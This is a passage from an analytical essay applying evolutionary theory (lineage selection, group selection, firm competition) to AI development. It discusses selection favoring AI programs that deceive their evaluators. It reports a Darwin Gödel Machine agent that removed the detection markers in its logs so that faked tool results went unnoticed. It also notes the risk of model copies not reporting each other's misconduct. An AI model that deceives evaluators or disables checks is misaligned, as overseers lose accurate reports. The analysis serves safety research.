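Harris starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. If descendants exactly resemble their parents, average fitness rises until every remaining type is equally fit. The theorem fails if mutation is common, because most mutations are harmful and pull average fitness down. If small mutations ruin most of the fittest type's offspring, a less fit type whose mutants nearly all survive can replace it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

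Because an AI's successor may hardly resemble it, Harris represents possible programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. Each program has some probability of designing each of the programs on the branches below it, and no program appears twice. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants are given. People decide that amount, but not which successors the program proposes.

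In this model, fitness can fall forever. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, which is always a little worse than its parent. People then have no better branch to favor, so selection can't stop the decline.

What matters in the long run is how well a program's whole line of descent does. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the amount of descendants that one unit of program $n$ has after $s$ generations. Harris defines the program's lineage exponent as

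$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Harris measures a lineage's average growth factor per generation over a very long time. If growth keeps speeding up and slowing down over longer and longer periods, this average may not approach a limit, so Harris uses an upper and a lower version. For example, if design A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while design B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, then B's lineage has the higher long-run average.

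| Generations | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 58 |

Program A has a lineage exponent of 1, and program B has a lineage exponent of 1.5. A company that compared them after one generation would choose A, but after ten generations about 97% of the population would descend from B. Selection in this model favors programs that are good at designing good designers, so people who want to steer the process have to examine what a program builds as well as how well it does its own job.

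A program's lineage exponent can never be higher than an ancestor's, because the ancestor's descendants include all of the program's descendants. When every program has an exponent, branches with lower exponents than the original program's eventually shrink to a negligible share. A branch can look unpromising for a while and still survive, because a less fit design may be a necessary step towards a much better one.

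### Locking in a good design

Harris finds that average fitness will rise to the highest level the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

In the example, suppose 10% of each program's descendants are locked copies. After one generation, design A has 0.2 units of locked copies with a fitness of 2 and 1.8 units of ordinary descendants with a fitness of 1. The locked copies then double every generation and reach about 102 units by the tenth, compared with 58 for design B. A's less fit successors no longer matter much, because copies of A itself survive.

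Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which every program has at least a chance $\eta$ of producing some successor as fit as itself. Average fitness may then keep going up and down, and Harris can guarantee only that long-run growth won't fall below $\eta$ times the best fitness within reach.

Developers can do something like locking by keeping old releases in service, since they can copy the weights exactly. But Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas customers may use an old model less as their needs change. Locking also preserves whatever traits people have been rewarding, including any they rewarded by mistake.

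High average fitness does not guarantee safety. The population can settle near the maximum while a tiny share of programs remains dangerous, and even that may be too many if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. The problem is worse if fitness has no upper limit, because a new design can be so much fitter than everything before it that its descendants make up nearly the whole next generation, and many of them may be very poor. This can happen repeatedly even with locking.

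### When deception pays

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that deceptive and honest programs are equally good at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their maximum.

Suppose the most capable programs leave an average of 1.5 descendants each per generation, and can leave another 0.5 by fooling their evaluators. In the tenth generation, an honest program has about 58 descendants on average, while an equally capable deceptive one has 1,024. The evaluators get capable programs, but those programs are also as deceptive as possible.

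Harris's result assumes that deception gets programs more computing power than honesty does. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to reverse that advantage, the same theorem would predict honest programs. Experiments are needed to measure how often people reward deception.

As a remedy, he proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the task, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human judge. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. An objective test is harder to write for good medical advice, or for whether an assistant tells its user unwelcome news.

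The model also leaves out much of what planning normally involves. Its programs can't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or react to what people do. A real AI that understood how people allocate computing power could design its successors to suit the evaluators. Harris's conclusions may therefore understate how quickly deception could spread, although the model also omits people's ability to adapt their checks.

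### How much faster is planned evolution?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how quickly a population recovers when its environment changes. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and those who choose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed.

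Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a lineage is by its growth regret, the growth it can expect to lose in each generation compared with the best possible behavior. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the lineage chooses it, growth regret is

$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

In the main example, the success rate of the first action changes from 40% to 60%. A lineage in which 40% still choose that action has a growth regret of 0.081 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically grows about 8% less per generation than a perfectly adapted lineage.

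At the time of the change, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to catch up:

- In Darwinian evolution, nobody's inherited behavior changes, so the population improves only as the rare well-adapted lineage takes over.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of the gap between their behavior and the best behavior in each generation, and their descendants inherit the improvement.
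- In agent-directed evolution, they first create variants of themselves, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

| Growth regret still remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 generations | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
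| 0.1% | 160 generations | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In this example, agent-directed evolution is fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. Lo and Zhao prove that this order holds for sufficiently demanding targets if learning is effective enough. Here, learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closed only 5%, Darwinian evolution would be faster than Lamarckian evolution in the long run. As the learners slowly improved, the well-adapted lineage would lose its advantage and stop taking over. The population would then depend on slow learning.

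Trying ten variants has limited benefit because even the best attempt can close only half the gap. When each attempt costs money, it is best to make fewer attempts at hard problems, where no single attempt can achieve much. If an attempt could close the whole gap, the benefit of more attempts would have no upper limit, though each extra one would still add less than the last.

The contrast with Darwinian evolution results partly from the example's assumptions. The well-adapted lineage is rare for most of the 145 generations, and the model has no mutation that could produce more individuals like it. Lo and Zhao also assume that every lesson and every variant moves behavior in the right direction. The table therefore shows the value of good foresight, but not whether AI developers have it.

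### Reaching the wrong target faster

To study bad foresight, Lo and Zhao give the evaluator a mistaken target. Learning and search then move the agents towards that target as quickly as they would towards the right one. More variants get them there sooner but don't correct the mistake.

Suppose the best share is still 60% and the agents start at 40%. If the evaluator's target is 50%, their growth regret falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there. If the target is 30%, it rises to 0.192, more than twice its starting value. The evaluator rates the agents as improving in every generation. After five generations, learning alone has moved them 41% of the way to the wrong target, and learning with one variant per generation has typically moved them 87%.

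In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because reproduction depends on real results, not the evaluator's opinion. The lineage that behaved correctly from the start outgrows the others. But starting from one individual in 10,000, it would take roughly 48 generations to become half the population if the mistaken target were 30%, and about 460 if it were 50%, because smaller errors reduce reproduction less and so last longer.

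AI development may lack this safeguard. In Harris's model, the people who evaluate the programs also decide which ones reproduce, so there is nobody to correct their mistakes. A company that uses the same test to train its models and to choose which one to release is in a similar position. Customers may notice a fault later, but only if it affects them in a way they can see.

Lo and Zhao report a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves. Researchers had added markers to the agents' logs to detect when an agent made up the results of using a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which kept the test from detecting the problem but did not fix it.

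This is a problem for Harris's remedy. An automated test removes the advantage of fooling a human judge, but an agent that disables the test can leave people just as badly informed. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation, including checks on real-world results before developers keep an improvement. Such checks are most useful if developers don't also use them to choose between designs, which would make the checks another target for the search.

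### Whose plans?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. Lo and Zhao credit Farmer and Belin with anticipating this in 1991. Farmer and Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. They expected this evolution to be much faster than biological evolution, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

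Lo and Zhao give a recent example of AI-directed search in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 formalizing and checking it in the proof language Lean. As Campbell would have expected, even very capable planners relied on variation and selection because they couldn't know beforehand which approach would work.

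It mattered little that AIs had planned how to reach the answer, because people had set the problem and Lean could reliably check whether the proof was valid. Research on AI itself often lacks such a test. No comparable program can check whether a new model will stay honest when nobody is watching.

People can keep control of reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich's idea of domestication requires, and still lose much of their influence over the result. Darwin's breeders chose from variations that arose without any aim. If an AI instead considers a thousand possible successors and shows its developers the ten that best meet its own standards, the developers can choose only among those ten. They have even less influence if AIs also write the tests and summarize the results. An error in the AI's standards could then affect both the designs and the checks that should catch it.

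Foresight can speed up AI evolution and steer it before any selection takes place, so the history of wild populations is a poor guide to its speed or direction. But planners still have to test designs whose behavior they can't predict, and designs still spread according to what helps them get more copies or computing power. Planners also compete with one another, and if Hendrycks is right about the pressure on cautious companies, planners' foresight will have less influence on which models people use.

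## Does selection act on AI models, on firms or on whole societies?

An AI agent that grabs computing time from the other agents in its company may finish more of its own work, so the company makes more copies of it. But a company full of such agents gets less done, and may lose customers to a rival whose agents share. Competition between agents therefore favors grabbing but competition between companies favors sharing, and which behavior spreads depends on how strong selection is at each level. Biologists have argued about the same problem in animals since Darwin.

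### The group selection dispute

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin noticed that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children. His solution, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, was that a tribe with many such members "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection".

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards took this much further in 1962. He argued that many animals limit their breeding when their numbers are high, because groups that bred without restraint had eaten all their food and died out. George Williams attacked this kind of reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A herd of fast deer escapes wolves more often than a herd of slow ones, but each deer is fast because speed helped its own ancestors, and the benefit to the herd is a by-product. Williams recommended explaining traits by selection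 among alternative genes, the simplest form of selection, unless the evidence clearly showed that this wasn't enough.

Critics of group selection also pointed to what Dawkins called "subversion from within", in which selfish members spread inside a group of altruists, like the thieving foxes in Hendrycks's textbook. Animals usually reproduce much faster than groups do, so selfish members can take over a group before it fails.

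Williams's rule could discourage people from collecting the evidence that would test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on units of selection gives the example of the myxoma virus, which became less deadly some years after Australia began using it to kill rabbits. Some biologists thought milder viruses had outcompeted deadlier ones as individuals. Others thought groups of mild viruses, each group living in one rabbit, had spread better than groups of deadly ones. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd pointed out that the argument couldn't be settled because nobody knew whether a rabbit usually caught one strain or a mixture. Williams later wrote that her analysis made more sense than any other he had seen. For AI, it similarly matters whether a company runs one model or several, because models can't compete with each other inside a company that runs only one.

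The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson led a revival of group selection theory with *Unto Others* (1998). They argued that altruism can spread if groups with more altruists outgrow other groups by enough to make up for the altruists' losses within each group. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that this later work no longer assumed that group selection easily wins, and accepted that selection within groups often undermines it.

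### Splitting the Price equation by level

Suppose there are two groups of 100, and offspring always resemble their parents. In the first group, cooperators have a fitness of 2.0 and selfish members 2.2. The second group has fewer cooperators, so everyone in it does worse. Cooperators there have a fitness of 1.0 and selfish members 1.2.

| | Cooperators | Selfish | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
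| First group, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First group, after | 160 | 44 | 78.4% |
| Second group, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second group, after | 20 | 96 | 17.2% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 180 | 140 | 56.25% |

Cooperators lose share inside both groups and still become more common overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. The Price equation can separate the two effects. If $Z_k$ is the share of cooperators in group $k$ and $W_k$ is the group's average fitness, then for groups of equal size

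$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w,z)\right]}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term measures selection between groups, and the second is the average of selection within them. The groups' average fitnesses are 2.04 and 1.16, and the overall average is 1.6. The covariance between groups is 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.132, so the first term is 0.132 / 1.6 = +0.0825. The covariance inside each group is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032, so the second term is −0.032 / 1.6 = −0.02. The two terms add up to +0.0625, the rise from 50% to 56.25%.

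The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate and never divide. If the benefit to everyone rises in proportion to the group's share of cooperators, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 68% after five generations and then falls. By then the first group makes up 95% of the population, so it can add little by outgrowing the rest, and its selfish members are still increasing faster than its cooperators. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating differences between groups, for example founding new groups mostly from cooperators.

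Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of group selection by how they measure a group's success. One counts the individuals a group produces, as in the example, and the other counts the new groups it founds, whatever their size. The two measures can give different results. When some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, OpenAI lost researchers and gained a rival, but by the second measure it succeeded, because it produced a new company with some of its methods.

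### Two descriptions of one process

Many biologists explain altruism by kin selection rather than group selection, since relatives are likely to share the trait of helping. Gardner argues that the Price equation largely resolved the dispute by showing that the two approaches divide the same total effect of selection in different ways.

In the two-group example, cooperating costs an individual 0.2 in fitness, whichever group it belongs to. If the pattern in the figures holds, moving from a group with no cooperators to one made up entirely of cooperators would add about 1.67. The average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68% cooperators, and the average selfish individual to one that is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 1.67 gives 0.6, which is more than the cost of 0.2, so cooperation spreads. The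 total change is again +0.0625, now divided into +0.094 from cooperators being in more cooperative groups and −0.031 from the cost of cooperating.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reports that opinions on the two accounts range from complete equivalence to equivalence only under very limited conditions. Much of the disagreement concerns cases where the effect of helping depends on what the partner does. The example avoids this problem because cooperation costs the same in both groups.

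The split by level can also mislead. Suppose that fast AI systems have a fitness of 2 and slow ones a fitness of 1, no matter which company runs them. One of two companies has 80 fast systems out of 100, and the other has 20 out of 100. The share of fast systems rises from 50% to 66.7%. Under the equation, 6 of those 16.7 percentage points count as selection between companies, although the companies made no difference.

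Contextual analysis, a regression method that some evolutionary biologists prefer, avoids this mistake. It compares individuals that have the same trait but belong to different groups. A fast system does equally well in either company, so the company has no effect. In the earlier example, the group did have an effect, because a cooperator had a fitness of 2.0 in one group and 1.0 in the other. Researchers could do something similar with AI by following one model with public weights that several companies offer. If it spreads equally well from all of them, its own traits probably matter more than the company.

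Selection between groups can be strong when people arrange it. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir bred hens from the best cages instead of choosing the best individual layers, which may owe their success to bullying their neighbors. Yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. A developer who scores AI agents individually could similarly end up with agents that do well by getting in each other's way. Scoring whole teams could avoid this, but it would also reward agents that cover up each other's mistakes if the evaluators didn't notice.

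### Evidence from human groups

Genetic differences between neighboring human groups tend to be small, because people move and marry across group boundaries. Differences in customs can survive migration better, because newcomers often adopt local customs to fit in or avoid punishment. According to the theory of cultural group selection, these pressures keep groups different, and groups whose customs help them cooperate then replace, absorb or influence the others.

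In a 1995 study of warfare in New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tested how fast selection among groups could spread a custom. In the regions they examined, between 1.6% and 31.3% of local groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, usually because the survivors scattered and joined other groups. The researchers estimated that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way from one group to most of the others.

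That is fast enough to matter for the growth of large societies, but very slow compared with AI development. If developers released a new generation of models every three months, 500 years would cover 2,000 generations. The destruction of badly run societies is therefore unlikely to correct a harmful trend in AI in time. Groups can change faster, and without conquest, by copying successful neighbors, but they have to recognize what made those neighbors successful.

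In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighboring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure culture. On average, about 8% of the cultural variation and about 0.5% of the genetic variation lay between countries rather than within them. With these shares in place of the 0.36 in the two-group example, a cultural trait could spread if its benefit to the group were more than 12.5 times its cost to the individual. A genetic trait would need a benefit more than 200 times the cost.

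These figures show that culture provides more variation between groups for selection to act on, but they don't show that group selection happened. People in two countries may answer a survey differently because one country is richer, and their answers may have little to do with how well either country competes.

In 2016, Richerson and colleagues made a broader case, arguing that culture is inherited and can evolve, that this inheritance includes the norms behind institutions, and that large groups differ enough for selection to act on them. They also argued that groups compete, that culture affects which ones win, and that this process explains some features of human cooperation better than rival explanations do. They accepted that if any of these claims were false, researchers would have to return to other explanations.

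Smith agrees that cultural groups compete but doubts that people adopt norms as passively as they do in the models. People judge, design and change their norms for selfish reasons when they can. Selfish people can still design rules that help the whole group, because they often do well when their group does, especially in a conflict. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised a different problem in 2011. They found that villages of a single people in India, the Pahari Korwa, differed widely in how much they cooperated, which suggests that local circumstances can produce differences that look cultural.

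Smith's objection is especially relevant to AI companies, whose rules come from managers and lawyers. A company might adopt careful testing because its managers expect customers to value it, even if no careless company has gone bankrupt. If so, good rules can spread much faster than the New Guinea figures suggest, and so can bad rules that managers expect to be profitable.

### How the prediction changes with the level

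Selection could act on AI at several levels at once, and each rewards something different.

| Level | What counts as success | What selection might favor | Possible effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | Developers build many successors from it | Models that are easy to adapt and have few restrictions | Safety limits disappear when they get in developers' way |
| Product | Customers buy it and keep using it | Systems that are useful, pleasant and hard to replace | Better service, but also flattery and dependence |
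| Firm | The firm grows, or others copy it | AIs that work well together and do what the firm wants | Less sabotage inside the firm, but harm to outsiders if it pays |
| State | The state outlasts or dominates its rivals | AIs that add to wealth, surveillance and military power | Protection from other states, with fewer limits on one's own |

Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will be selfish needs to specify whether they will be selfish towards their own company or towards everyone else. An agent that takes resources from its own company is selfish towards the company. Competition between companies works against such an agent, and a manager might remove it. An agent that helps its company deceive customers is selfish towards everyone else but cooperates with the company, so a manager might promote it.

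In Darwin's tribes, too, members' generosity to each other helped them defeat their neighbors. Selection between armies would favor military AIs that are loyal, reliable and good at coordinating, all qualities that the army that owns them would value. Evidence that AIs have become more cooperative is therefore reassuring only if we also know whom they cooperate with and against whom.

A government can limit this problem by punishing companies that harm outsiders, much as a company can remove an agent that harms it. But governments also compete with each other. If strict rules make a country's AI industry weaker than its rival's, selection between states could favor relaxing the rules that protect citizens from companies. Protecting people would then require an agreement between states. Because there is only one world, there would be no selection at a higher level to favor such an agreement.

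Cooperation between AIs is easier when they are copies of the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a game. When two altruists meet, they get 11 units of fitness each, and when two selfish players meet, they get 5 each. If a selfish player meets an altruist, the selfish player gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. When players meet at random, selfish players always do better. When altruists meet only altruists, they get 11 each while selfish players get 5. If altruists are rare, they do better than selfish players once their chance of meeting another altruist exceeds 45%.

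In a company that uses one model, the chance that two interacting agents are copies of the same model may be close to 100%. This could help teams of agents work well together, but it could also make it risky to use one copy to supervise another, because reporting a copy's misconduct may harm the group that selection has favored. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding accurate reports or by using an unrelated model as the supervisor.

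Selection acts more strongly on firms when poorly performing firms fail and when firms differ from one another. If every firm rents the same few models, AI behavior will vary little between firms, and more of the selection will take place between the companies that make the models.

### When groups become individuals

Sometimes selection between groups becomes so effective that the group turns into an individual. Eörs Szathmáry, who later wrote about evolvable AI, described such changes with John Maynard Smith in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. In each case, parts that once reproduced independently came to depend on the reproduction of the whole.

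Biologists divide these transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as when the descendants of one cell stay together and form a body. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, as when two microbes merged to form the ancestor of all animal and plant cells. One of the two became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

It is hard to explain how a group starts to reproduce before it has evolved any means of doing so. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the group's surroundings can make this possible at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria might form mats around reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the mats apart, so the mats can differ. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles their old one. The mats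 now reproduce in a loose sense, although the bacteria have evolved no special ability to make this happen.

Rainey describes an experiment that created this situation in the laboratory. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to yellow, meaning an equal mixture, the red bacteria survived. Selection between wells had overcome the green bacteria's growth advantage within them.

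Rainey doesn't think human societies are individuals in this sense. Societies compete, and one may replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. A society doesn't produce new societies that resemble it, as a beehive produces new hives. Other researchers disagree about how close humans have come to forming a higher-level individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports one proposal that closed groups of people with their own culture formed such an individual more than half a million years ago, and another that whole societies are slowly becoming primitive organisms.

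### People and AI as one unit

Rainey considers a merger between people and AI much more likely. People already reproduce and pass on their traits, and a simple rule could make AI systems on personal devices do the same. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI system and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's devices. Each person and AI would then form a pair that resembles the parents' pair. If some pairs had more children than others because of how the person and the AI worked together, selection would act on pairs.

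In this scenario, people would gradually become more dependent on their AI systems, because pairs of a person and an AI that worked well together would leave more descendants. Eventually the arrangement might continue without the law. Rainey thinks parts of this arrangement already exist, since children often inherit their parents' phones, apps and subscriptions. He also worries that a state or a religious group could try to control behavior by altering what parents pass on.

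Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three ways in which AI could become part of such a change:

- A central AI system that doesn't reproduce could influence which people do well and have children.
- AI systems could reproduce on their own and form partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did.
- AI systems could pass from parents to children, as in his earlier proposal.

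Only the last two could produce a new individual. A system that everyone uses can change human evolution, much as farming did, but the combination of person and AI is a new individual only if it reproduces and itself meets Lewontin's conditions. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, adds that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could come to evolve in this way.

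Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg had emphasized the central system more in a 2025 PNAS article. They began by imagining a global AI that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function", in a passage reposted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a merger in AI's influence on people's partners, careers and education, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In a possible future, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI coordinated information.

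These signs show dependence, which is only part of what a transition requires. A city depends completely on its electricity supply, but cities and power stations don't reproduce together. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) notes that Rainey and Hochberg themselves think it is hard to predict how such a change would be adaptive.

The inheritance of personal AI systems faces two practical obstacles, time and product updates. If 1% of people belonged to a type of pair that had 10% more children than the others, that type would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population. Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law that would start it, but selection would need centuries to have much effect. And if a company updates its product by sending the same new model to every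 device, it erases much of what children inherited from their parents' systems and most of the differences between pairs.

The process Rainey suggests for businesses could happen faster than human generations turn over. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, however, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit workers and build a company much like the original. Markets could then select among families of companies, and the companies might hire and keep the people who best followed the AI's instructions.

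This seems the most plausible of Rainey's scenarios, because franchises already do something similar with a manual. It would also be group selection in Okasha's second sense, with daughter companies as the offspring. But the owners could still change the system between copies, and the workers, unlike cells in a body, could leave and still live and have children.

Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute's announcement that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. Although the whole became more stable, its parts could lose their independence, as when mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI, because selection would act on the combination of the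 two regardless of which came first.

*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents Rainey's conditions as a way to recognize such a transition, but the conditions also suggest how people could prevent one. If children could freely replace the AI systems they inherited, and workers could move between companies with different systems, the fates of people and AI would stay separate enough that people could leave a partnership that served them badly.

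## How strongly do markets select among firms?

In Hendrycks's scenario, AI companies that keep paying people to check their systems lose to companies that drop the checks. Economists have reasoned similarly about firms since the mid-twentieth century, though usually about efficiency, not safety. They have also measured how quickly efficient firms grow at the expense of inefficient ones, and found that the effect is surprisingly weak among established manufacturers.

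### Profit without foresight

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms choose whatever will bring the highest profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that managers can't follow this rule, because each choice has many possible outcomes and nobody knows beforehand which will occur. He thought economists could still predict what kinds of firm would last. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has gas stations, an economist who knows this can predict which travelers will still be moving later.

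An industry can therefore change even if no firm in it does. Suppose wages rise and every manager says the firm won't cut jobs. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the industry's average number of workers per machine falls. Likewise, if careful AI developers kept failing, the AI industry could become more careless without any developer deciding to take more risks.

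But Alchian argued that a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and that it competes only with the rivals it actually has. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. If an AI company with a 15% profit margin starts spending 3% of its revenue on safety tests, its margin is still 12%. The tests endanger it only if rivals that skip them use the savings to cut prices, improve their products or win over its investors.

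Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its policies were good, unless we know how many companies started.

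Alchian treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Managers who don't know why a rival succeeded copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and some accidentally improve on it by copying badly. Such copying can also spread traits that didn't cause the success. If the most successful AI developer also tests its models less than others do, competitors might cut their own testing even though the success came from better engineers.

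### Do survivors behave as if they maximized profit?

Milton Friedman made a much stronger claim in 1953. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), he argued that a firm prospers and expands when it behaves as a well-informed profit maximizer would, even if it does so out of habit or by chance. Other firms lose resources, in his view, so economists can treat businesses as if they maximized profit. The prediction that competition will remove every costly precaution is closer to Friedman's claim than to Alchian's, because it rules out a company that earns more than it needs to survive and spends the surplus on safety.

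Friedman allowed one exception, writing that a firm that doesn't behave like a maximizer "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". This matters for AI companies, many of which spend investors' money for years before they make a profit.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work, and Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, returned to Winter's criticism thirty years later. Selection reliably favors profit maximizers only if several conditions hold:

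- Some firm has to try the most profitable behavior, because selection can't favor what nobody does.
- The behavior has to last. A firm that makes the best decision by chance this year may not repeat it next year, so its growth won't make good decisions more common.
- Profitable firms have to expand. Owners who are content with their firm's size, or who spend the profits elsewhere, interrupt the process.
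- The behavior has to remain profitable after the firms that practice it have grown. Their growth changes prices, and a rule that suited the old prices may not suit the new ones.

Careless AI development might not spread, for the same reasons. A company might skip its tests for one model because it is short of staff, then run them for the next. And if careless companies grew until their systems caused frequent accidents, customers might start paying more for systems from careful companies.

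Friedman's claim can also fail when there are few firms. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may gain an advantage by behaving spitefully, which means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on its rivals. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million when both maximize profit. If one floods the market, it might earn $8 million while its rival earns $5 million, and it may then outlast its rival. An AI company could do this by selling below cost. A large one could also support a testing law that costs it 1% of its revenue but costs a smaller competitor 5%, so spite could sometimes lead to stricter safety rules.

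The economist Edith Penrose objected to the whole comparison with biology in a 1952 article that Levallois discusses in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* She argued that people's motives and decisions are a main cause of what firms do, and that a biological analogy leaves them out. She also thought the analogy made the growth of firms seem natural, even inevitable, and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. As an example, she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest".

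Penrose was partly unfair to Alchian, who had said he didn't deny that people act on purpose. Her worry about inevitability applies well to AI. An executive who says that competition leaves no choice may be describing a real constraint or avoiding responsibility for a decision. We can't tell which without knowing how strong the competition is. Later in life, Penrose became less critical and praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

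### How Nelson and Winter's firms compete

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, replaced the profit-maximizing firm with one that follows routines. Much of a routine is know-how that nobody has written down, so it tends to last, and other firms find it hard to copy exactly. In a simple version of their model, the same steps occur in every period:

1. Each firm produces as much as its machines and current routines allow, without calculating the best amount.
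2. The industry's total output determines the price. Firms with better routines earn more per machine, because everyone sells at the same price.
3. Firms search for better routines. A search may turn up a new technique, a copy of the best technique in the industry, or nothing. A firm that spends more on research has more chances, and it adopts what it finds only if this is an improvement.
4. Profitable firms buy more machines, and unprofitable firms shrink as their machines wear out.

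Suppose two firms have 100 machines each. Each year, the first makes 1 unit per machine and the second makes 1.1. Units sell for $1 each, and running and maintaining a machine costs $0.90 a year, so the first firm earns $0.10 per machine and the second $0.20. If a new machine costs $1 and both firms reinvest all their profit, they will have 110 and 120 machines the next year.

The two firms now make 242 units together. If customers still spend $210 in total, the price falls to about $0.87. The second firm earns about $0.05 per machine, but the first loses about $0.03, although it works as it did before. If it had copied its rival's routine in time, the two firms would have made 253 units, the price would have fallen to $0.83, and both would have earned about $0.01 per machine. The better routine would have spread to the whole industry without any firm closing, and customers would have gained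 the most.

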